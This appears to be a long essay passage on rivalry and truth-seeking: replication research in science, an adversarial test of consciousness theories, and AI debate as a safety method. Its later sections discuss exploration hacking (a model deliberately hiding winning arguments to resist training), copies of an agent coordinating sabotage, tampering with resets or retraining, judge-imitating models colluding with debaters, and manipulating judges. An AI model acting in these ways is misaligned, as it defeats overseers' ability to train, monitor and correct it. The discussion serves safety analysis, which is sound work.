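*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises the results of SCORE, the largest recent programme. In SCORE, 865 researchers examined papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. Researchers tried to replicate 164 papers by asking the same question with new data. Of these, 49% replicated successfully, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern. The average effect, measured as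 a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Laboratory biology has similar problems. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated experiments that used three common methods, and reported the results in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, first released as a preprint in 2025. An independent committee accepted 96 replications of 47 experiments as valid. Between 15% and 45% of these experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the researchers used. The journal *eLife* published a version in 2026 and assessed the evidence as convincing.

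SCORE researchers reanalysed the original data from 143 papers and got the same numbers, at least approximately, for 74% of them, but they could find data for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. They also gave the original data from 100 papers to at least five analysts per paper, who chose their own methods. These analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, reached the opposite conclusion 2% of the time, and found no clear effect the rest of the time.

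In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) examined 110 articles from leading journals. They found that more than 85% of claims were computationally reproducible, and that 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction in robustness checks. These rates can't be compared directly with SCORE's 49%, because a finding that arose by chance will usually still appear when someone reanalyses the same data.

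A replication rate depends on how good the replications are as well as how many of the original findings are true, so a 49% rate doesn't mean that half of published findings are false. If replications confirm true findings 80% of the time and false ones 2.5% of the time, a 49% rate means that 60% of the findings are true. If they confirm true findings only 60% of the time, about 81% are true. Replications are also more likely to miss a true effect when the original study overestimated its size, because they may then have too few participants. A study with 123 participants has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.10.

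A low rate doesn't prove that competition is to blame either. Heesen points out that there may be few true discoveries to make in a field. Even the careful laboratory in the table above, with a false positive rate of 5%, gets 36% of its published findings wrong, because so few of its hypotheses are true. None of these programmes compared ambitious scientists with scientists who had no careers to advance. A high rate doesn't prove that the findings are true, since an experiment with a misleading design may give the same misleading result every time.

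SCORE also asked people to predict which findings would replicate, and the best methods were right 76% and 78% of the time. This suggests that researchers can often recognise a weak finding, even after a journal has published it and its authors have received credit. Automated predictions were not consistently effective.

### Rewarding the test instead of the result

Registered reports are one way to change the incentives. A journal reviews the question and methods before the scientist collects any data, and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as she follows the plan. If journals published every study in Smaldino and McElreath's model, the careless laboratory would have 76.5 papers and the careful one 62.5, so the careless laboratory's lead would fall from about 155% to 22%.

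The remaining 22% comes from working faster, which is the problem Heesen describes. Reviewers could reduce it by rejecting careless designs in advance. Merely announcing a plan beforehand discourages scientists from changing their hypothesis to fit the data, but it is a weaker remedy because it doesn't guarantee that a negative result gets published. Registered reports are less useful for discoveries that nobody planned to look for.

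Another remedy is to give scientists credit for replication. *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) argues that the replication crisis arose partly because nobody in the affected fields has explicit responsibility for replication or gets rewarded for it. When Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, failed to replicate a published result, a journal rejected her paper for lacking novelty, according to The New York Times. The US National Institutes of Health plans to fund replications of key ideas and is developing a journal for them. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, doubts that this will be enough, because universities may still ignore replications when they hire and promote people.

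Researchers who replicate studies can also have bad incentives. If overturning a famous finding brings more attention than confirming it, a small, careless replication may help their careers most, because it will often miss a real effect. Similarly, AI critics trained only to defeat a solver learned to invent errors. Credit for replication would therefore work better if it depended on the study's quality rather than its outcome.

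In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with opposing theories agree on an experiment and on what each theory predicts before they see the results. They remain rivals, but it is harder for either side to explain away a failed prediction. In a press release by Dueweke for the Allen Institute, Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who took part in one such collaboration, called the method powerful but little used because it is so difficult.

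### Two theories of consciousness

Koch's example is a contest between two theories of how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience. In global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene defends, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and it arises mainly towards the back of the brain.

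*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Supporters of both theories and a neutral group of researchers registered in advance the design, the predictions and how they would interpret possible results. The researchers then showed images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with scanners and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

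| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | At the back of the brain | In the prefrontal cortex as well | In both areas, but the prefrontal cortex lacked some of it |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasted, and there was generally no burst when the image disappeared |
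| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | Frontal and visual areas did, but there was no lasting synchrony at the back |

Each theory passed some tests and failed others that its own supporters had accepted. Before this, supporters of the two theories had mostly gathered evidence separately. If each side had run its own experiments, one could have reported the lasting activity at the back of the brain, the other could have reported the synchrony between frontal and visual areas, and both theories would have looked successful.

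The argument continued after the experiment. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that debate between the camps has at times been acrimonious and reached a low point in 2023, after the researchers announced their first results. More than 100 academics signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. An agreed test can settle whether a prediction was right, but critics who never accepted the test can still argue that the prediction has little to do with the theory, or that the theory was never worth testing.

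The paper calls for a quantitative framework for testing theories. Without one, it is hard to say how much to lower confidence in a theory that fails one prediction and passes another. Two rival theories can also both be wrong. PsyPost mentions one review that listed 22 biological theories of consciousness and a broader one that counted more than 200, so one rival's failure is only weak support for the other. A debate between two AI systems has the same weakness if both answers are wrong.

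Still, rivalry seems to have been useful here. Each side had a reason to insist on predictions that the other might get wrong, and neither could change its predictions once the data came in. Similarly, in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater won far more often when the liar had to name a digit in advance. In the simulation of 100 laboratories, by contrast, the labs competed to produce positive results, and no rule set how careful their tests had to be.

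Setting the test took a lot of work by people outside the contest. The Cogitate Consortium, the neutral group that ran the experiments, needed seven years from its first meeting in Seattle to publication. Its members thanked Dehaene and Tononi for trusting the group to test their hypotheses. Without that trust, the two sides would have had no agreed test that their theories could fail.

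## Who keeps the rules, and what the rules must secure

The rival theories of consciousness faced a fair test largely because people outside the contest organised it. The argument for competition has a fifth condition, that the rules, the judge and the rewards stay as designed. Competition may not be able to meet this condition, because a competitor who is winning under bad rules has no reason to complain about them.

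### Why credit may need people who care about truth

Uygun Tunc and Pritchard criticise the "invisible hand" argument, which holds that scientists who pursue only credit produce knowledge as a side effect. Hull thought that selfish and altruistic motives usually lead to much the same behaviour in science. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard reply that this seems true only because the argument's defenders studied science at its most successful.

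Researchers with different motives behave differently when a field's standards are weak. Suppose psychologists have no reliable questionnaire for measuring loneliness. A researcher who mainly wants the truth might stop publishing on loneliness and work on a better questionnaire. One who wants both truth and promotion will probably use the standard questionnaire and settle doubtful choices in whatever way makes the paper easier to publish. One who wants only credit will do whatever gets published, including fraud if the risk is low enough. If the questionnaire were good and journals were careful, all three might write the same paper.

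Their argument that credit is not enough goes roughly as follows:

1. Credit rewards something other than knowledge itself, such as publications, so people can earn it with flawed or fake work if they can get away with it.
2. They often can. Peer review misses a lot of error and fraud, misconduct is hard to establish, and the penalties are lower than in other institutions.
3. Science also keeps changing, for example from individual research to large collaborations, so nobody can write rules that will work for ever.
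4. Someone therefore has to keep watching and adjusting the rules.
5. No further system of credit gives anyone a selfish reason to do this well, so the people who do it must value truth for its own sake.
6. If there are too few of these people, especially among those who run scientific institutions, science may be unable to repair its own incentives.

They also cite evidence against Hull's idea that citations help science police itself. Citation counts do not distinguish studies that replicated from studies that failed to, or even retracted articles from those still in the literature.

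### Whether good incentives could be enough

The philosopher K. Brad Wray defended an intermediate view in 2000. He agreed with Hull that scientists mainly want credit, but thought that earlier scientists had deliberately designed institutions in which the pursuit of credit produces knowledge. On this view, the people who set up the rules must care about truth, but the scientists who later work under them can be motivated by ambition. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard agree that the institutions were designed, but deny that anyone can design them once and for all.

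A defender of incentives could answer that science can reward people for maintaining the rules too. The Open Science Collaboration published its replications of psychology studies in *Science*, one of the most prestigious journals, so exposing weak research can evidently earn credit. But someone has to decide which reforms deserve credit, and that person's incentives matter as well, so at some point somebody probably has to do the job properly without being rewarded for it.

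Rules that nobody designs can also turn out badly. In *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, Handfield and Zollman (2025) model how conventions for ordering authors' names emerge. Some fields list the biggest contributor first, while others use alphabetical order or put the senior author last. Conventions that ignore who contributed most can evolve when the researchers who would give up a favourable position face the strongest pressure to adapt. Handfield and Zollman suggest that these conventions may discourage valuable collaborations. For example, a junior researcher might turn down a project if she would do most of the work but get no more recognition than anyone else.

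Uygun Tunc and Pritchard's best-supported claim is that the rules need constant maintenance. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation and Heesen's model both show how ordinary rewards can favour careless work, and the replication studies suggest that a lot of published work is unreliable. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard's claim that science needs a "significant proportion" of virtuous scientists is weaker. They don't estimate the proportion, and a few conscientious journal editors and funders might be enough.

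Their definition of virtue also makes the conclusion easier to reach, because it requires a scientist to be competent and reliably get good results as well as care about truth. Bright's noble liars also care about truth, but they would make poor guardians of the rules.

### Relying on people without trusting them

Scientists who seek credit also have to use each other's results. An epidemiologist usually can't redo a statistician's analysis, so many philosophers conclude that science requires trust. *Incentivizing Replication Is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust* (2021) argues that the desire for credit cannot explain why scientists trust each other's assertions by default. It concludes that science policy should not focus only on reforming incentives.

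*Science Without Trust* (Machery, 2025) argues that scientists can rely on each other without trusting each other. Trusting a colleague's report means assuming she has good reasons for it, while relying on her means assuming only that she is able to give a well-founded report and is trying to. Machery compares this to choosing a baseball team. Even the best hitters rarely get a hit more than 35% of the time, so a manager should not assume that one of them will get a hit, but it can still be sensible to pick him.

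Similarly, a lost hiker may follow directions from someone who isn't sure of them, and ask again when she meets somebody else. Relying on people is reasonable, even if their motives aren't noble, as long as the hiker or scientist has reliable signs of their ability and effort.

Machery accepts that scientists usually trust each other and denies only that they have to, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. His proposal also needs people to maintain the rules, because someone has to notice when a sign of ability is no longer reliable. If scientists treat a long list of publications as such a sign, they will rely on laboratories like the careless ones in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

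The judge in an AI debate cannot even rely on the debaters, because a debater trained to win tries to give well-founded reports only when they help it win. She needs evidence she can check, or an opponent who will object. But anyone who uses the verdict has to rely on the people who set up the debate.

### What the debaters cannot do for themselves

The people who keep the rules must at least choose the questions, train or select the judge, set the payoffs and notice when something goes wrong. A mistake in any of these can spoil a debate even when both sides argue well. For instance, if the question is whether a research paper contains false claims, a paper full of true but misleading claims will pass.

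Kenton and colleagues did all four jobs in their experiment. They noticed that long critiques were winning too often, so they limited the length. They could see this because they had the correct answers, which did not affect the players' rewards. Telling the critic to be honest would not have fixed the problem, since the rewards overrode such instructions.

A debater who is losing under bad rules has a reason to complain. The solver could have objected that its opponent was padding its critiques, but only to the same judge who was impressed by the padding. Courts deal with this problem by letting the loser appeal to different judges. An AI debate has no similar process unless the developer provides one.

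The case for conscientious rule-keepers therefore seems to apply to AI debate too, with the difference that a developer can change the rules overnight, without needing a large proportion of a community to agree. But then a handful of people may decide everything, and they probably work for a company that would like to find that debate reliably produces truth.

### Four claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for the AI agent that does research in an offline datacentre. It has four main claims:

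| Claim | Evidence it needs | What people outside the debate must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to play about as well as they can | A proof that practical models can play this well, and evidence that they have not left better strategies untried | Test whether either side is holding back |
| Models that play this well rarely give wrong answers | Proofs about the rules of the debate, and measurements of judges' errors | Provide good judgements, and check any AI model that imitates them |
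| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | Evidence that debate and retraining continue as planned | Keep the retraining going, and do it often enough |
| A small number of errors cannot cause a disaster | An analysis of how many harmful actions sabotage would take | Isolate the system, reset it, and let outsiders verify this |

All four claims depend partly on people outside the contest. Rivalry does most of its work in the second one.

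The developer cannot support that second claim by comparing the system's answers with the correct ones, because nobody knows the correct ones. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. The developer would have to show that debate gives almost the same answers as this process, and that the process is nearly always right.

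The process could reach a wrong answer even with careful judges. An experienced researcher may know that a plan is bad without being able to prove it in steps. A debater might also use "safe" to mean "passed our tests" in one part of an argument and "will not cause harm" in another. A judge who sees only one part will not notice the switch. Cross-examination would help catch this, but prover-estimator debate, the method in the sketch, does not include it.

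Asking people to judge every debate in training would be too slow, so the sketch uses an AI model that imitates human judges. People would have to test both their own judgements and the model's. The model might deliberately misrepresent how people would judge, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

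### Errors that remain during use

In the sketch, debate and retraining continue for as long as the agent is in use. But retraining corrects only errors the judge can recognise, and it comes too late if one bad action can cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to low-stakes settings, where a disaster would take many bad actions.

An average error rate can be misleading here. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, an average of one action per run is harmful, and sabotage requires five harmful actions in the same run. If the harmful actions happen at random, fewer than 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. But an agent that misbehaves on purpose could take five harmful actions in one of every five runs and none in the others. It would have the same average but succeed in 20% of runs.

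Resetting the datacentre after every run should make this kind of planning harder, because no copy of the agent can remember what earlier copies did. Buhl and colleagues accept that copies might still coordinate without communicating, since they are all the same system. For example, each copy might independently decide to misbehave only when the research is about monitoring AI systems. The agent might also interfere with the reset. The unauthorised message board that METR described is a reason for developers not to assume that isolation works.

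In the comments on the version UK AISI posted online, one of the researchers called the low-stakes claim the weakest of the four. People might not keep to the planned set-up, perhaps because the system persuades them not to, or the agent might tamper with its own retraining. Either would clearly violate the fifth condition.

### Arguments that a model never tries

Exploration hacking is the biggest threat to the claim that training teaches the models to play well. Suppose a critic has found a flaw that would win the debate but deliberately keeps it secret. If it mentioned the flaw in even one debate out of 1,000, training would reward that response and make it more common, but if it never does, training has nothing to reinforce, and the critic may appear to have reached the limit of its ability.

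In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in particular ways, and these models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities. Current leading models can also reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training. Neither finding shows that models resist training in practice without being trained to.

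Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, but say nobody knows how to get it reliably. They suggest freezing the model that makes the argument and continuing to train its opponent. If the first model's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't hiding a better strategy. But this test would be misleading if the opponent were holding back too. They also suggest drawing many answers from a more trusted model and seeing how much reward the best of them would earn. That gives only a lower limit on the available reward, since the trusted model may not know the winning argument.

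A commenter on the UK AISI version argued that a complete solution would be nearly as hard as the whole problem of aligning AI. Suppose the model has learned a password that people could check but nobody would guess. Trial and error in training would never make the model reveal it. A guarantee that covered this case would amount to getting the model to reveal anything it has learned that people can verify. The commenter thought partial solutions for less capable systems were quite feasible, and the safety case assumes a system that is only slightly superhuman.

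### Judges out of their depth

Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining difficult truths, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. One of the researchers replied that they were also unsure, but thought honesty had a better chance when debaters split their arguments into small claims, because a debater can then lose over one manipulative step instead of hiding it among many others.

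Wei Dai worried about questions that people have never considered. People handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow, and once they accept a bad philosophical argument, it can be hard to talk them out of it. A debate could confront judges with such questions during training, by accident or because a debater benefits from their confusion.

Irving answered with an analogy from physics. People who knew only Newton's theory could not have worked out relativity on request, but they could have said at what speeds they had tested the theory. Similarly, a judge could refuse to decide a question that goes beyond what people understand. Debate would then leave unanswered some questions that the AI system could answer correctly. Irving acknowledged that this is acceptable only if people can get by without those answers, which might not be true in a fierce competition between several AI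 systems.

### When the rule-keepers are competing too

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, has a more general worry that competition pushes people towards whatever beliefs and AI systems help them win, whether or not they would endorse these on reflection. He distinguishes competition from deliberation, in which people work out what they want and learn from each other. He would like AI systems to handle the competing, so that people can deliberate at their own pace without the result depending on who is ahead.

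Persuasion makes deliberation hard to separate from competition. If Alice and Bob discuss what to do with their shared future, each can learn from the other's arguments, but each can also share facts selectively and play on the other's fears. Both then have a reason to become smarter quickly, or to hand the discussion over to an AI system they don't fully trust. Christiano had no clean solution.

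Christiano also saw a benefit in competition, because a community that reasons very badly normally loses out to communities with more accurate views. Without competition, it could go on making the same mistakes with enormous resources. Wei Dai thought this understated the point. He suggested that most societies may reason as well as they do only because they copied successful rivals or feared conquest, and that their standards would drift like fashions if the pressure stopped. Christiano saw little evidence that such a decline would be permanent. He guessed that people would lose about 20% of the future's potential value through poor deliberation, and that competition could prevent perhaps a quarter of that loss. Wei Dai guessed that the loss would easily exceed 50%.

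These numbers are only guesses, but the worry applies to AI debate. Two debaters may compete under excellent rules while the company running the debate races another company. The company then has a reason to use a cheaper judge, hold fewer debates or stop looking for failures, and the rivalry between the debaters does nothing to prevent this.

### A policy debate with an AI judge

Some of these problems appear in Robin Hanson's *LLM-judged policy debates* (2026), which proposes a public version of debate. Hanson observes that conventional wisdom about policy often conflicts with what experts know about the details, and that people accuse experts who say so of political bias. A language model usually repeats the conventional wisdom when asked a simple question, but it has also learned many of the details, and Hanson expects people to accuse it of bias less often.

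In his draft procedure, two debaters agree on a policy claim and on a language model to judge it. All three begin by stating a position in about 100 words. Each debater then has perhaps a day to write an analysis of up to about 2,000 words, citing expert sources, and the model replies with an analysis and an updated position. This cycle runs three times, and the model's final position is the verdict. The participants might also agree in advance on a framework, such as economic efficiency, and train the model to apply it.

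The judge model replies between rounds, so debaters can correct it before the verdict if it has misunderstood a source. But the replies also show each debater which arguments are working, so a debater who cares only about winning gets two chances to adapt to the judge's weaknesses. One reader objected that language models are too easy to manipulate and that the debates would become a game of magic phrases. The evidence from training supports this concern, although a few rounds with a person would put much less pressure on the judge than training does.

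Another reader disputed the claim that people seldom accuse language models of bias, and added that outsiders can't refute such accusations because they can't trace how a model reached its answer. Agreeing on the judge beforehand would help the two debaters accept the verdict, but it might not persuade anyone else. Hanson's procedure might still be a cheap way to bring neglected research into a public argument, since readers could follow up the sources without accepting the verdict.

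### Courts, science and AI debate

Courts, science and AI debate all use rivalry, but they support it in different ways. The table describes how each typically works, but there are many exceptions.

| | Court | Science | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests | Yes, over the verdict | Between rivals, but people who built on the same result may all want to protect it | Yes, in the scores, but copies of one model may share other aims |
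| Access to evidence | Each side holds some of it, and may have to disclose it | Anyone can look for more, but authors often don't share their data | Both debaters usually see the same material, and the judge may not |
| Tests independent of persuasion | Some, such as forensic tests | Experiments and replications | Some, such as running code or verifying quotations |
| Penalties for exposed falsehood | Losing the case, or prosecution for perjury | Retraction and loss of reputation, but often very little | A lower reward |
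| Equal resources | Often not | Often not | Easy to arrange |
| Independent judges | Usually | Partly, since reviewers may be rivals or friends | Only if the developer arranges it |
| Time for correction | Appeals, usually within a deadline | No limit | None after the verdict, unless someone reopens the question |
| Entry of new challengers | Rare | Open to anyone with the skills and equipment | Only if the developer admits them |

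AI debate's only clear advantage is that both sides have equal resources. Its penalties are easy to apply, but they depend on the judge noticing the falsehood. A developer could improve several other features, for example by letting an outside organisation choose the judge or enter its own critic.

The largest difference is that science does not have to reach a verdict on any particular day. If a judge had held a debate about continental drift in 1930, du Toit, who defended it, would probably have lost. But the question stayed open, and studies of the sea floor in the 1950s and 1960s helped convince most geologists that continents move. The researchers didn't have to be more persuasive than du Toit's opponents, because they had evidence that nobody had in 1930.

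In an AI debate, the same mistake would reward the wrong side. If the debate were part of training, the reward would also make the winning style of argument more common. A longer debate would not have helped in 1930, because neither side could have produced the missing evidence.

A developer could imitate science by settling some questions later and adjusting the rewards. Suppose a debater wins 60% of the time when it argues for a false answer that suits the judge's prejudices, and 40% of the time when it argues for the truth. If each win earns one point, lying scores higher on average. Now suppose that experiments later settle one question in ten, and that a debater who won with a false answer then loses four points. Lying then earns an average of 0.36 points per debate, while honesty still earns 0.40.

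This works only if the debater can't predict which questions an experiment will settle. If it can, it will be honest about those and lie about the rest. Many questions people would want debated, such as whether a research plan is sensible, may never get a clear test. The result may also arrive after the developer has replaced the model that won. A scientist who published a false result ten years ago usually still has a reputation to lose, but a penalty for an old model affects its successor only if the developer kept the record and uses it in training.
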